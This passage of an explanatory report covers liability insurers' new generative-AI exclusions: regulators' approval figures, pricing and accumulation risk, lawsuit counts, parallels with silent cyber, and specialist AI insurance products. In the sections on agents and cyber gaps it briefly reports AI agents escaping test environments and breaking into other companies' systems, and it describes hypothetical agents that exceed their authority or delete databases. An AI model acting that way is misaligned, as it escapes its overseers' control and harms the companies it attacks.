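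- It removed the insurer's duty to defend, which regulators often regard as overreach.
- It conflicted with a new state law on AI.

ISO's wording avoids the most basic of these objections because it includes a definition. An insurer that writes its own exclusion for anything involving AI is more open to the complaint that the exclusion is too broad.

Insuraviews found that regulators had approved more than 41% of the filings and disapproved less than 1%. One presenter said that something this new would usually meet more resistance, and thought regulators were treating the exclusions as a standard way to manage risk. The presenters didn't rule out that regulators would later demand more specific wording.

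The refusal rate probably understates how often regulators object. A regulator who dislikes a form can send the insurer questions first, and if the insurer then rewrites or withdraws the form, that would not count as a disapproval.

A regulator's permission also doesn't stop a court from reading an exclusion narrowly, as some courts did with the pollution exclusion.

#### How can approval rates of 41% and 80% both be right?

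Two days after Insuraviews' data ended, The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI. This seems to contradict Insuraviews' figure of 41%, but regulators had disapproved less than 1% of requests, not the remaining 59%.

Most of the remaining filings were probably still waiting for a decision. Suppose insurers file 1,000 forms between January and April. By late April, regulators have approved 410, refused 5 and not yet decided on 585. They have approved 41% of all the filings but almost 99% of those they have decided on. If they approve another 400 by August, the share of all filings approved rises to 81%, even though no regulator has become more lenient.

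In Trades Coverage's later count, 58% of records were in force by July 31. That fits this explanation, since we would expect the share to rise as regulators worked through a backlog. However, Trades Coverage and Insuraviews used different methods, so the two percentages don't form a proper trend.

Some state systems also don't issue formal approvals. In a file-and-use state, the regulator may only record that it has received a form, and the insurer can use it. A researcher who counts only filings marked "approved" would miss that form.

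The two figures also describe different insurers. PYMNTS reports that the 80% covers general liability requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. Large insurers have staff who deal with regulators all year and may submit filings with fewer problems. They may also have filed earlier than the insurers in Insuraviews' sample, giving regulators more time to decide.

Others have described the 80% figure more broadly when repeating it. In the body of its paper, CSIS attributes the requests to subsidiaries of large insurers, but in the summary it attributes them simply to insurers, which makes the figure sound like a rate for the whole industry.

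PYMNTS reports that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests. These states may have received more requests or decided them sooner, so their regulators aren't necessarily more permissive.

### Has the NAIC stepped in?

The NAIC cannot approve policy forms, but it can write model laws and guidance for states to adopt. Its work on AI mainly concerns insurers' own use of the technology, such as software that sets prices or decides claims. CSIS notes that the NAIC's 2023 bulletin, which sets expectations for governance and testing, does not deal with the AI that insurers' customers use.

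The NAIC's latest project also focuses on insurers' own use of AI. In a pilot that began in March 2026, 12 state regulators are testing a tool for reviewing insurers' AI systems, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The regulators planned to send inquiries to selected insurers based in their states and to use the tool when examining those insurers' finances and treatment of customers. A regulator could learn from this how an insurer's software handles claims, but not how many of the insurer's policies exclude coverage for a customer's chatbot.

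CSIS has proposed that the NAIC bring state and federal officials together in a working group on AI exclusions before the current wording becomes entrenched, but there is no sign that the NAIC has acted on this. In the meantime, each state decides for itself whether to question an exclusion. Regulators could also ask insurers how many policies they have added an exclusion to, a figure that is still missing, without any change to the forms.

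### What about other countries?

ISO writes its forms for the US market, so American filing counts are very little help in judging how common the exclusions are elsewhere. The Australian trade article reported that commercial insurers had moved from "discussing to implementing" AI exclusions, but its evidence was mainly the release of ISO's forms. Darryl Smith, a partner at the law firm Clyde & Co, told the publication that the 2026 renewals would give the first real indication of how widely insurers intended to adopt AI exclusions.

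The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025. According to the survey's findings, as quoted by CSIS, the answers rested mostly on "views and opinions rather than data". Insurers often didn't know whether a customer used AI in its ordinary business and collected little information about such use when they sold a policy.

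CSIS reports that China's government, by contrast, has announced measures to make AI insurance more affordable and easier for businesses to obtain, as part of a wider effort to speed up the use of AI across the economy.

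## Why are insurers excluding AI, and are they right to?

Insurers want AI exclusions because they have never charged for AI losses, have little data for setting premiums, and fear that one faulty system could harm thousands of their customers at once. Brokers and policyholders reply that few claims have appeared and that AI mostly causes familiar accidents in a new way. The insurers' case is strong for very large losses that many customers share, but much weaker for an ordinary mistake at one business, which ISO's broadest form also excludes.

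### Why is AI hard to price?

An insurer sets its prices mainly from past claims. Suppose it covers 10,000 restaurants, and their customers make 200 injury claims in an average year. If the average claim costs $30,000, the total is $6 million, so the insurer needs $600 a year from each restaurant, plus something for expenses, profit and unusually bad years.

Insurers do not know how often generative AI claims will occur or what they will cost. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry think tank, assessed the technology against nine criteria for an insurable risk that the actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. It found that there is too little loss data to estimate frequency or cost reliably, and that businesses use the technology in such different ways that insurers can learn little about one business's claims from another's.

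It also found that insurers know much less than their customers about how those customers use AI. One result is adverse selection, in which the businesses most likely to have a loss are the keenest to buy cover, so a price based on the average customer is too low. Another is moral hazard, in which a business takes less care because it has insurance, for example by letting staff skip the check on a chatbot's work. In the association's survey of businesses, demand for AI cover was higher among those that had already suffered a severe AI failure. This may be a sign of adverse selection, or those businesses may simply have realised after the failure that they needed insurance.

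The association calls its own ratings subjective. CSIS, which bases much of its argument on them, counts three outright failures, but one passage includes loss frequency among the three and another has average loss in its place. The association expects enough losses in the medium term for insurers to measure their frequency. It also considers older AI, such as systems that classify or predict, relatively insurable, which supports ISO's decision to exclude only generative AI and counts against Berkley's much wider definition.

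Existing liability premiums don't account for AI. Chubb's chief executive, Evan Greenberg, described AI liability as "not contemplated in casualty underwriting to date" (Hemenway 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*). (Casualty insurance is mostly liability insurance.) CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re as saying that CGL insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". The usual way of pricing a CGL policy could even move the premium in the wrong direction. Insurers often base a contractor's premium on its payroll, so a firm that replaces two estimators with a chatbot may pay less, although it produces as many estimates as before.

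CSIS cites four cases to show how unpredictable the costs are: Air Canada's C$812 chatbot case, Arup's $25 million deepfake loss, a $110 million defamation claim against Google and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The range is real, but it is a poor guide to what AI would cost insurers under commercial general liability (CGL) policies. Air Canada's customer lost only money, Arup's loss was a theft, and CGL policies exclude most copyright claims. CGL policies also cap the damages the insurer pays, often at $1 million per accident.

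Insurers now also worry about AI agents. ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions for agents, and insurers' concern has since grown because of incidents in which agents escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems.

### One faulty model at 1,000 firms

Accumulation is the insurers' best argument, as a hypothetical example shows. An insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of an AI error that costs $500,000. Expected claims are $5 million a year, so the insurer charges each firm $7,500 and collects $7.5 million.

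If the errors are independent, about ten firms have a loss in a typical year, and more than 20 do in fewer than one year in 500. Twenty losses cost $10 million, so the insurer could survive almost any year with $2.5 million of its own money in reserve.

Now suppose all 1,000 firms use the same model, and the only danger is a fault in it. The fault has a 1% chance of appearing each year and harms every firm when it does. The expected cost is still $5 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $500 million in a year when the fault appears.

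| | Independent errors | One shared faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per year | $5 million | $5 million |
| Typical year | About 10 losses | No losses |
| Very bad year | 20 losses, $10 million | 1,000 losses, $500 million |
| Money needed beyond that year's premiums | $2.5 million | $492.5 million |

If investors wanted an 8% annual return for putting their money at risk in the insurer's reserves, that return would cost about $200 per firm for the independent errors and about $39,000 per firm for the shared model. Few firms would pay $39,000 for cover worth $5,000 a year on average. Insuring more firms would make the insurer's results steadier only if their errors were independent. Another 1,000 firms using the shared model would double the insurer's loss if the model failed.

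Insurers normally pass some of their largest losses to reinsurers, which sell insurance to insurers. A reinsurer can balance a hurricane in Florida against a quiet year in Japan, but businesses in both places use the same AI models, so one failure could cause losses in both at once. In a March 2026 report quoted in The Royal Gazette's *insurers struggling to keep up with spread of AI risks*, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warned that AI failures could spread "instantly across industries and borders". Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers can't afford one provider's mistake becoming "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

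Insurers have withdrawn from this kind of risk before. After IRA bombings in London in the early 1990s, reinsurers stopped covering terrorism damage to commercial property, and the British government helped set up a shared pool to replace them.

Real AI losses would fall between the two columns of the table because firms use different models and versions, give them different tasks, and sometimes check the answers. If the shared fault harmed only 5% of the 1,000 firms, the insurer would owe $25 million, which would make for a bad year but is far less than $500 million. The whole argument depends on that percentage, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of it.

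Accumulation also seems less likely for the physical injuries in Coverage A than for other losses. A faulty AI agent could delete databases at 1,000 companies overnight, but CGL policies don't cover that loss. A bad structural calculation would bring down 1,000 floors only if contractors asked similar questions, received the same error, failed to notice it, and built from it.

Lyons gives a different example, in which a badly calibrated vision system on a production line passes a whole defective batch and causes thousands of identical claims. This is a serious problem for the manufacturer, but all the claims fall under one customer's policy, whose annual limit caps the damages the insurer pays. A vision system that only passes or fails products is probably not generative AI, so ISO's exclusion would not apply to the loss.

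An insurer that mainly fears a shared fault could use a narrower clause that caps its total payments for AI losses or excludes only faults that harm many businesses at once. Gallagher Re recommends that reinsurers set limits on accumulated losses, and Chubb's guide for buyers mentions "systemic risk exclusions" among the possible disputes over cyber policies. An exclusion for widespread faults can be hard to apply, because the first firm to make a claim may not know whether others will follow. But the risk of accumulated losses doesn't explain why CG 40 47 also excludes isolated ones, such as when a bakery's chatbot leaves almonds off a label.

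### Would insurers otherwise turn customers away?

Verisk's Joseph Lam defends exclusions as a way to keep insurance available. He told Jergler that without them, underwriters who lack the stability to accept a risk "might just walk away" from it.

A company that makes industrial dough mixers might use a chatbot to write its safety manuals. An underwriter may be comfortable insuring the mixers but have no idea how often the manuals are wrong. With an AI exclusion, the underwriter can still cover claims over a faulty blade guard or a visitor's fall in the showroom. If the underwriter refuses to insure the company at all, the company loses that cover too, so a policy with an exclusion may well be better for it than no policy.

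Lam's argument does not justify adding the exclusion to every policy. Insurers kept selling CGL cover throughout 2025, before ISO's forms took effect, when employees at many of their customers were already using chatbots. For a typical roofer or restaurant, then, the alternative to an exclusion was silent cover, which insurers were willing to provide. The argument is strongest when underwriters add the exclusion only for customers whose use of AI could plausibly hurt somebody.

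### What do the lawsuit counts measure?

The most widely quoted evidence of rising risk is that the number of US lawsuits over generative AI grew 978% from 2021 to 2025. The figure comes from a March report by the broker Gallagher Re, produced with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo. It is based on litigation data from Testudo, which sells insurance against AI lawsuits.

The 978% increase is so large partly because the starting number was small. Press accounts usually omit that number, but other figures from the report allow an estimate. According to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026), the total passed 700 lawsuits between 2020 and 2025, and annual growth in filings rose from 59% in 2023–24 to 137% in 2024–25. CSIS applies the 978% to the cumulative total, which would mean about 65 lawsuits by the end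 of 2021. If it instead describes new filings per year, the figures imply just over 30 in 2021 and about 350 in 2025.

Other researchers got very different totals for 2025, because they disagree about what an AI lawsuit is.

| Source of the count | What it includes | Filings in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| J.S. Held | AI lawsuits that the consulting firm tracks | 84 |
| AI Law Wiki | AI cases in federal district courts | 94 |
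| Wolfe Research | Consumer lawsuits related to AI against US businesses | About 800 |

The J.S. Held figure comes from Ocean Tomo, part of the firm. In July, J.S. Held's *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge* (2026) counted another 73 lawsuits in the first half of 2026 and said filings were on pace to more than double in a year. But 73 in six months is a pace of 146 a year, about 74% more than 84 and short of double. Growth is still fast, and all of these counts show an increase.

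None of them measures insured losses, though. Patent claims made up 11.9% of the lawsuits in Gallagher Re's report and copyright claims 11.2%, and CGL policies exclude most claims of both kinds. Another 10.2% were "personal injury" claims, which in this report means claims over things like privacy violations and misuse of data, not bodily injury.

Many of the defendants are also very different from a typical CGL customer. AI Law Wiki's *AI Litigation Trends Report 2026* (2026), a secondary source that draws on an analysis from the legal site JD Supra, lists OpenAI as a defendant in 71 of 168 federal cases. Claims against businesses that only use AI may become more common. Gallagher Re says courts generally hold a business responsible for the output of the AI tools it uses. An insurer that pays such a claim may struggle to recover the money from the tool's developer, whose contract typically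 caps liability at one year's fees.

A count of lawsuits also doesn't account for how many businesses use AI. If the number of lawsuits and the number of businesses using AI both grow tenfold, the risk per business hasn't changed. The count also doesn't show how much anyone paid. Still, the number of lawsuits alone matters somewhat to liability insurers, because they often have to pay for the defence even when the claimant loses.

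Companies that sell AI insurance helped produce several of the most alarming publications on this subject. One was Testudo's work with Gallagher Re. Another was Lockton Re's warning about unpriced AI risk, which it wrote with Armilla (Araullo, 2026, *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*). The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also sells AI cover, co-wrote a July report estimating that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover. The data may be accurate, but these companies have a reason to publicize the largest numbers they can find.

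### Marsh's objection

In January 2026, Intelligent Insurer's *AI-driven insurance losses feeding through into market* (2026) reported Gallagher's view that such losses were beginning to appear. In October, John Doyle of Marsh described AI claims as very limited so far, which is compatible with Gallagher's view.

A small number of claims is weak evidence that the risk is small. Insurers often don't record that AI was involved, and claims under an occurrence policy can arrive years after an injury. Asbestos, for example, produced costly claims decades after insurers sold the policies.

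Marsh's better argument is that nobody can separate AI from the ordinary causes of a loss. Saini quotes Nick Studer calling it "impossible to unbundle" from the chain of events. This also casts doubt on the complaint that premiums never accounted for AI. Suppose 40 of the 200 claims against the 10,000 restaurants come from allergy labels that employees got wrong. Those claims cost $1.2 million, so they already make up $120 of the $600 each restaurant pays. If chatbots take over the labels and make as many mistakes as the employees did, the old price is still right, and if they make fewer, it is too high.

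When an insurer adds an AI exclusion to a policy that used to cover the same harm but doesn't lower the premium, it is still charging for a risk it no longer covers. It also has to find out whether AI caused each error, which wouldn't affect coverage without the exclusion. If a customer has an allergic reaction because a restaurant's label omitted almonds, for example, the insurer has to find out who wrote the label. If a chatbot drafted it and a manager edited it, the insurer and the restaurant can argue about whether the chatbot or the manager left out the almonds.

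The insurers' best reply is that AI may change how many mistakes happen and how much each one costs. Chubb's guide, like Studer, says most AI incidents will look like familiar claims, but it warns that a system can repeat an error across thousands of transactions before anyone notices. Chubb also expects higher defence costs, because lawyers may struggle to establish why a system gave a particular answer. If the restaurants all belong to one chain, the chatbot's mistake could appear on the labels in every branch, and past claims about individual employees' mistakes would then be a poor basis for predicting losses.

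Doyle said Marsh was "not trying to poke insurers" and wanted to understand how AI risks accumulate across customers. Studer allowed that some AI risks may be completely new to insurance. The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest, because his objection to broad exclusions is strongest for everyday claims, while the insurers' fears are most reasonable for rare disasters that hit many customers at once.

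### What do Chubb and the market expect?

Chubb's Greenberg took a middle position that month. He said on the company's third-quarter earnings call that he could imagine a combination of clearer wording, exclusions and separate AI liability cover, Hemenway reported. Greenberg expected insurers to distinguish between customers, because their exposures vary, and thought standards for certifying good AI management might help. He said insurers have had to deal with new liabilities for 50 years and have "a pretty good template to follow".

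Distinguishing between customers makes more sense than treating a software developer and a roofer alike. But the combination that Greenberg described would also let insurers remove cover that customers already have and then sell it back to them. In the Geneva Association's survey, more than 60% of medium and large firms believed their insurance already covered generative AI risks. More than two thirds of all respondents said they would pay at least 10% more for such cover, but they weren't committing to buy it, and the association advises caution about that result.

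In June, Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* reported that insurers were reluctant to exclude AI because the liability market was softening and they had to compete harder for customers.

This pressure helps customers, but it doesn't show that the cover is safe to sell. An insurer may keep covering a risk it knows is underpriced because its competitors also cover it. Insurance Insider warns that ignoring AI could worsen existing concerns about reserves, the money insurers set aside for future claims. A shortfall could later lead to sudden price rises or much harsher exclusions.

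### Is this silent cyber again?

Both sides draw lessons from silent cyber. In May 2014, ISO introduced data breach exclusions for CGL policies, including one that changed only Coverage B, as CG 40 48 does now. These exclusions did not affect other policies that could pay for losses from a cyberattack, particularly property insurance.

In June 2017, attackers hid malicious software, later called NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread to companies around the world. The US and its allies blamed the Russian military. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance, which covered damage to computer data and software. Some of its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded hostile or warlike action.

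A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in 2021, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. The courts held that the exclusion applied to military action, not to an attack on the computers of a company that had no part in a war. Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, before the state's highest court could hear the case.

In 2019, Lloyd's of London told the insurers in its market that each policy must either expressly cover cyber losses or exclude them. According to Insurance Insider, the changes took several years to carry out across property, marine, liability and financial policies.

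Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature into a business of its own. CSIS dates the earliest significant policies to the late 1990s, when they offered narrow cover with very low limits. Large breaches between 2013 and 2017, at companies such as Target and Equifax, gave insurers the loss data they had lacked. US businesses now pay several billion dollars a year for separate cyber policies.

AI clearly resembles that earlier case, in which old policies covered a new cause of loss without mentioning it. Insurers had not charged for the risk and responded by excluding it, while specialists developed a separate product. CSIS quotes Gretchen Hoff Varner, a lawyer who has advised insurers on AI exclusions, as seeing "that same playbook" applied to AI. Lyons and Greenberg broadly agree.

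Insurers built a cyber market even though a single event can cause losses at many companies at once, so that danger doesn't make a risk uninsurable by itself. NotPetya spread between companies, and the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which CSIS itself mentions, crashed computers around the world after a faulty update to security software. This history doesn't support CSIS's sharp distinction that one AI model can fail everywhere, whereas a cyberattack normally stays within one organization's systems.

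The important difference between AI and cyber is that AI losses are harder for insurers to identify and exclude. A cyberattack is usually a distinct event, with an intruder and a date, whereas generative AI is becoming part of ordinary work and its mistakes can look like human ones. The Geneva Association's discussion of Japan adds that insurers can assess a company's cyber defences partly from public data, while AI use is mostly not visible from outside the company. Insurance Insider concludes that insurers will struggle to separate AI from other risks as cleanly as they did cyber.

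By 2014, insurers had been selling cyber policies for more than a decade, so a business that lost data breach cover under its CGL policy could buy a replacement. Specialist AI insurance is newer and offers limited amounts of cover.

The Merck case is of limited use to policyholders because Merck's insurers relied on a war exclusion that nobody had written for malicious software, while CG 40 47 names and defines generative AI. Insurers could reasonably conclude from the case that they should write a clear exclusion before a large loss occurs. But Lloyd's asked for clarity, which an insurer could also provide by confirming that its policy covers AI.

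The success of the cyber "template" is also in doubt. A 2025 study by the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, described by CSIS, found that cyber insurers competed more on price and breadth of cover than on improving customers' security. Insurers' ransom payments arguably also helped finance the criminals. Insurers could likewise profit from excluding AI and then selling separate cover for it without making anyone's use of AI safer.

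### What evidence would decide the dispute?

The most useful evidence would be claims records that show whether AI was involved. If half of the 10,000 restaurants used chatbots to write their allergy labels, the insurer would expect about 20 label claims a year from that half, based on its old claims record. Sixty claims would support the insurers' view that AI has made the risk worse, while ten would suggest that the exclusion removed cover just as the risk was falling. The insurer would need to compare similar restaurants, since those that adopt chatbots may also be larger or have longer menus.

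To test for accumulation, where one fault causes many losses at once, insurers need to know which models their customers use, but they seldom collect this information when they sell a policy. If they did, then when a popular model developed a serious fault, they could work out what share of its users suffered a loss. A share near 5% would suggest that ordinary limits and reinsurance can handle the problem, while a share near 100% would justify much stronger measures.

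Insurers could get some evidence about AI risks before losses occur. The broker Gallagher Re wants AI systems tested with realistic and hostile inputs, and retested whenever developers update a model, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. Without independent access to the systems, insurers may charge more to allow for their uncertainty. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents modelled on aviation's database of safety reports. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require companies to supply standardized incident data, because insurers are unlikely to produce it on their own.

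Studer's prediction about disputes is easier to check, because insurers know how many claims they refuse under AI exclusions and how often customers deny that AI caused the loss. If most refusals involve obvious chatbot errors that nobody contests, Marsh's fears were exaggerated. If insurers and customers regularly spend more arguing about the cause than the claim is worth, the exclusion is a poor way to control costs, even when it is legally valid.

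Because ISO's forms are optional, some insurers will exclude AI while others keep covering it for the same kinds of business. After several years, regulators could compare how much each group pays in claims for every dollar of premium, allowing for the likelihood that heavy AI users will choose insurers that cover them. This would be good evidence about everyday mistakes but poor evidence about a disaster that hits many firms at once. In the example of the 1,000 firms sharing one model, the insurer has a 90% chance of no claims in its first ten years but could still owe $500 million in the eleventh.

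## What insurance still covers AI losses?

A business whose CGL policy excludes generative AI may still be covered for an AI loss under another policy. An existing policy might cover the loss without mentioning AI, or it might have added wording that expressly covers AI. Such wording is most common in cyber and technology E&O insurance. The business can also buy a separate AI liability policy. Data leaks and clients' financial losses can usually be covered in one of these ways. Injuries are much harder to insure, because cyber and E&O policies usually exclude them whether or not AI was involved.

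### Policies that don't mention AI

When a policy is silent on AI, the kind of claim normally matters more than the technology behind it. In Fenwick's examples, a claim may fall under cyber, privacy or professional liability cover if employees paste customers' confidential data into an ordinary AI tool, and under E&O, media liability or CGL cover if the tool copies someone else's work into an advertisement. The claimant's lawyer partly decides which policy applies by choosing what to allege.

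Fenwick considers cyber insurance the most stable source of AI cover for now, but it wasn't designed for liability over what an AI system writes or recommends. Technology errors and omissions (E&O) insurance is a more natural fit for those claims, though some insurers have reportedly declined to cover them. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that losses from AI output can go uncovered. They aren't cyber incidents, and whether E&O, general liability or neither pays often depends on policy wording that predates the technology.

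AI agents can also expose gaps in cyber cover. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* points out that most cyber wordings require an unauthorized human intruder or malicious code deployed by a human. An agent acting alone doesn't clearly meet either requirement. Hugging Face has not disclosed a claim, so it isn't publicly known how its insurer would respond.

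Silent cover can still be worth a lot. George Lewin-Smith of Testudo told S&P Global that traditional insurers were already paying generative AI claims under policies that silently covered them. Testudo sells an alternative to those policies, so it has little to gain from saying that they pay. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that insurers' silent exposure to AI agents is concentrated in cyber, D&O, CGL and technology E&O policies, so a business with an AI loss should look for cover there.

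A table that the Geneva Association adapted from work by the broker Aon gives a much bleaker picture. It compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of insurance. By CSIS's count, cover is available in only 13 of the 112 combinations, limited in nine and excluded in the other 90. Most of those 90 never had cover, with or without AI. A crime policy, for example, doesn't normally cover physical injuries. CSIS is therefore unfair to treat the table as a picture of insurers' retreat from AI. The important question is whether at least one policy covers each risk. In the table, cover for injury and property damage depends entirely on CGL and product liability insurance, and the association published it before ISO's exclusions took effect.

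### Policies with added AI wording

Some insurers have added explicit AI cover to policies they already sold. CSIS reports that CFC did this in seven product lines in June 2026. AXA XL added a generative AI endorsement to its cyber policy in October 2024. The endorsement covers data poisoning (tampering with the data an AI system learns from), infringement of usage rights, and violations of the EU's AI Act. It applies only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative AI models, so it would not cover a law firm whose staff use ChatGPT.

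The cyber insurer Coalition announced an endorsement for deepfakes in December 2025. Suppose a company sends $400,000 to thieves after a fake video call from its finance director, then spends $30,000 on investigators and lawyers. The endorsement may pay the $30,000, but the company would probably need crime insurance to recover the $400,000. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses deepfakes to distinguish the cost of responding to a fraud from the stolen money.

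They also tried to measure how much AI cover insurers offer by comparing 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found a public position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations, and classified 53% of those as affirmatively covered, 28% as silent and 20% as excluded.

The 53% is a poor guide to the cover a typical business has. The researchers counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, and they warn that a count based on policy wording would be substantially lower. Their sample also included 14 affirmative AI products, so it was bound to contain a lot of affirmative cover. Even under this generous rule, they couldn't credit Google Cloud's insurance programme, which has had an AI endorsement since May 2025, with covering any particular threat, because its insurers' public materials don't name the threats it covers.

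Affirmative wording also leaves a policy's other exclusions in place. If an E&O policy expressly covers "AI errors" but excludes bodily injury, it still does not cover a client's claim for an injury caused by an AI error.

### What do the separate AI policies pay for?

The best-known sellers of separate AI cover are Testudo, Armilla, Munich Re and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Full policy wordings generally aren't public, so buyers must judge these products largely from the sellers' promotional announcements. None of the four advertises a price.

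| Seller | What triggers payment | Highest limit | Who bears the risk | How it assesses the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testudo | A third party's claim over AI output | $9.25 million | Apollo, Atrium and QBE | External review, no lengthy audit |
| Armilla | A claim over an AI system's error, output or action | $25 million | Lloyd's insurers, including Chaucer, Axis and Convex | Independent certification of the AI system |
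| Munich Re (aiSure) | AI performance below an agreed level | Set for each guarantee | Munich Re | Evaluation of the AI system |
| AIUC | Harm caused by an AI agent | $50 million | Other insurers | Audit with more than 5,000 simulations |

#### Testudo

Testudo's policy is the closest match to the cover that CG 40 47 removes. Big “I” lists five kinds of third-party claim that the policy covers: financial loss from AI errors, defamation and intellectual property infringement, bodily injury, property damage, and unauthorized disclosure of data. In National Mortgage News' *Insurers likely to exclude gen AI, startups wait in wings*, a company spokesman said the cover aligned with Verisk's exclusion because companies want "zero gaps", but this is a sales claim. The same article says the policy would cover discrimination and patent claims, which aren't on Big “I”'s list, so a buyer who needs either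 would need to check that the policy wording includes it.

Testudo is a Lloyd's coverholder, meaning insurers in the Lloyd's market authorize it to sell policies on their behalf. It had planned a $10 million limit, but Insurance Insider US's *Testudo launches AI-focused GL cover backed by Lloyd’s* reported a limit of $8.5 million at launch. Testudo later raised it to $9.25 million when two more insurers joined, according to one of them, Atrium. Testudo prices policies using a database of AI lawsuits and an outside review of the customer's AI risk.

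When Testudo announced the policy, it said it would not yet insure companies that develop generative AI, sell it as a service, or adapt a foundation model into a product. For example, Testudo would not insure a software firm that adapted a general-purpose model into a quoting tool for roofers, but it might insure the roofers who use the tool. The restriction probably still applies. In September 2026, CSIS described the product as aimed at medium and large companies that deploy generative AI, and Atrium's announcement also mentions only companies that use the technology.

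#### Armilla

Armilla, a Toronto company and Lloyd's coverholder, insures AI companies. When it launched its policy with Chaucer in 2025, the policy covered US customers for claims anywhere in the world, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The original trigger was what Armilla called "underperformance", in which an AI system failed to work as intended or made serious errors, and someone suffered damage as a result.

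The current policy is broader. Armilla (2026) lists coverage for third-party claims over model errors, harmful output, the decisions of AI agents, data leaks and property damage, plus defence costs and insurable fines under AI laws. The $25 million limit is the most the insurers will pay each company for all claims in a policy period. Every policy comes with an independent certification of the customer's AI system.

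Armilla calls this an "all risks" policy that now includes "traditional General Liability coverages". General liability cover normally includes bodily injury, but the announcement mentions property damage and not injury. The omission may be deliberate, so buyers should not assume that injury is covered.

Armilla and Chaucer also sell a package called Vanguard AI, in which the insurers agree in advance which policy applies to a loss. If a hacker steals customers' addresses through a retailer's chatbot, Chaucer's cyber and technology E&O cover applies first. If the chatbot reveals the addresses to another customer without a cyber event, the AI policy applies. A business that buys the two policies separately may have to wait while its insurers argue over which of them should pay.

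#### Munich Re

Since 2018, Munich Re has sold aiSure, which insures guarantees about an AI tool's performance and works differently from a liability policy. Suppose a software firm sells lenders a tool that reads mortgage applications. The firm guarantees that the tool will misread no more than 2% of them and promises each lender $100,000 if the error rate is higher. If the tool misreads 5%, the firm owes the lender $100,000, and Munich Re covers that payment. Nobody has to prove negligence or file a lawsuit, because the error rate alone triggers payment.

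A performance guarantee is useful to a software firm trying to win sceptical customers, but much less useful to a contractor worried about a collapsed beam, because it has nothing to do with whether anybody was hurt. Leung and colleagues say the price is based on volume, so a vendor whose product handles more work pays more. Each guarantee has its own limit, which also restricts what Munich Re could lose if many customers' systems failed together.

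#### AIUC

AIUC, based in San Francisco, combines a safety standard called AIUC-1, an audit against that standard, and insurance. Auditors try to make the customer's AI agent fail, leak data or act dangerously, and the price of the insurance reflects how safe the agent proves to be, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune's examples of insurable losses include those caused when a sales agent exposes customers' personal information or a finance assistant gives out wrong tax information.

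ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced that it was the first company with a policy backed by AIUC-1 and that its agents could now be insured "just like any other employee". Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* describes the assessment as more than 5,000 adversarial simulations modelled on real AI failures. That is far more scrutiny than Testudo's customers face, which may explain part of the difference in limits. But neither company names the policy's exclusions, so the comparison with an employee is hard to check. An ordinary CGL policy covers many injuries that employees cause, while AIUC's public materials, as Leung and colleagues summarize them, emphasize false statements, intellectual property and data leaks.

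#### Cowbell's policy for small businesses

From January 1, 2027, the cyber insurer Cowbell will sell a separate policy to small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents. Unlike Testudo's product, it covers the customer's own losses as well as claims against the customer. The policy pays after an "AI Incident". Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) lists examples such as an agent that exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or produces unsafe output. The retailer whose agent deleted its order database could meet this condition without having to show that anyone broke in.

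The policy may also pay for money an agent sends to the wrong place, usage charges from an agent stuck in a loop, and claims for bodily injury or property damage that result from relying on AI output. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes one of Cowbell's scenarios, in which a bookkeeping agent files clients' tax returns using old tax rates and the clients sue over the penalties. Cowbell will assess how closely a business monitors its agents, how much authority it gives them and what controls it has. The announcement gives neither a limit nor a price, and it lists only what the policy "may" cover, so the policy could still contain many exclusions.

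### Which policy would pay for which loss?

The table shows where cover is likely, doubtful or absent for five losses that generative AI clearly caused. The entries for cyber and E&O apply to policies with no AI exclusion. The last column leaves out aiSure, which is not a liability policy, and Cowbell's product, which is not yet on sale.

| Loss | CGL, no AI exclusion | CGL with CG 40 47 | Cyber | E&O | Separate AI policy |
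|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury to a customer | Likely | Absent | Usually absent | Usually absent | Likely from Testudo, doubtful from others |
| Damage to a customer's property | Likely | Absent | Usually absent | Usually absent | Likely from Testudo or Armilla |
| Defamation | Likely | Absent | Doubtful | Doubtful | Likely from Testudo or Armilla |
| A client's purely financial loss | Absent | Absent | Usually absent | Likely | Likely |
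| A leak of personal data | Usually absent | Absent | Likely | Doubtful | Likely |

Cyber and E&O policies may not cover defamation, because only some of them cover what a business publishes. The bakery with the libellous flyer might have this cover in its cyber policy, but the cover is often limited to material published online, which would exclude a printed flyer.

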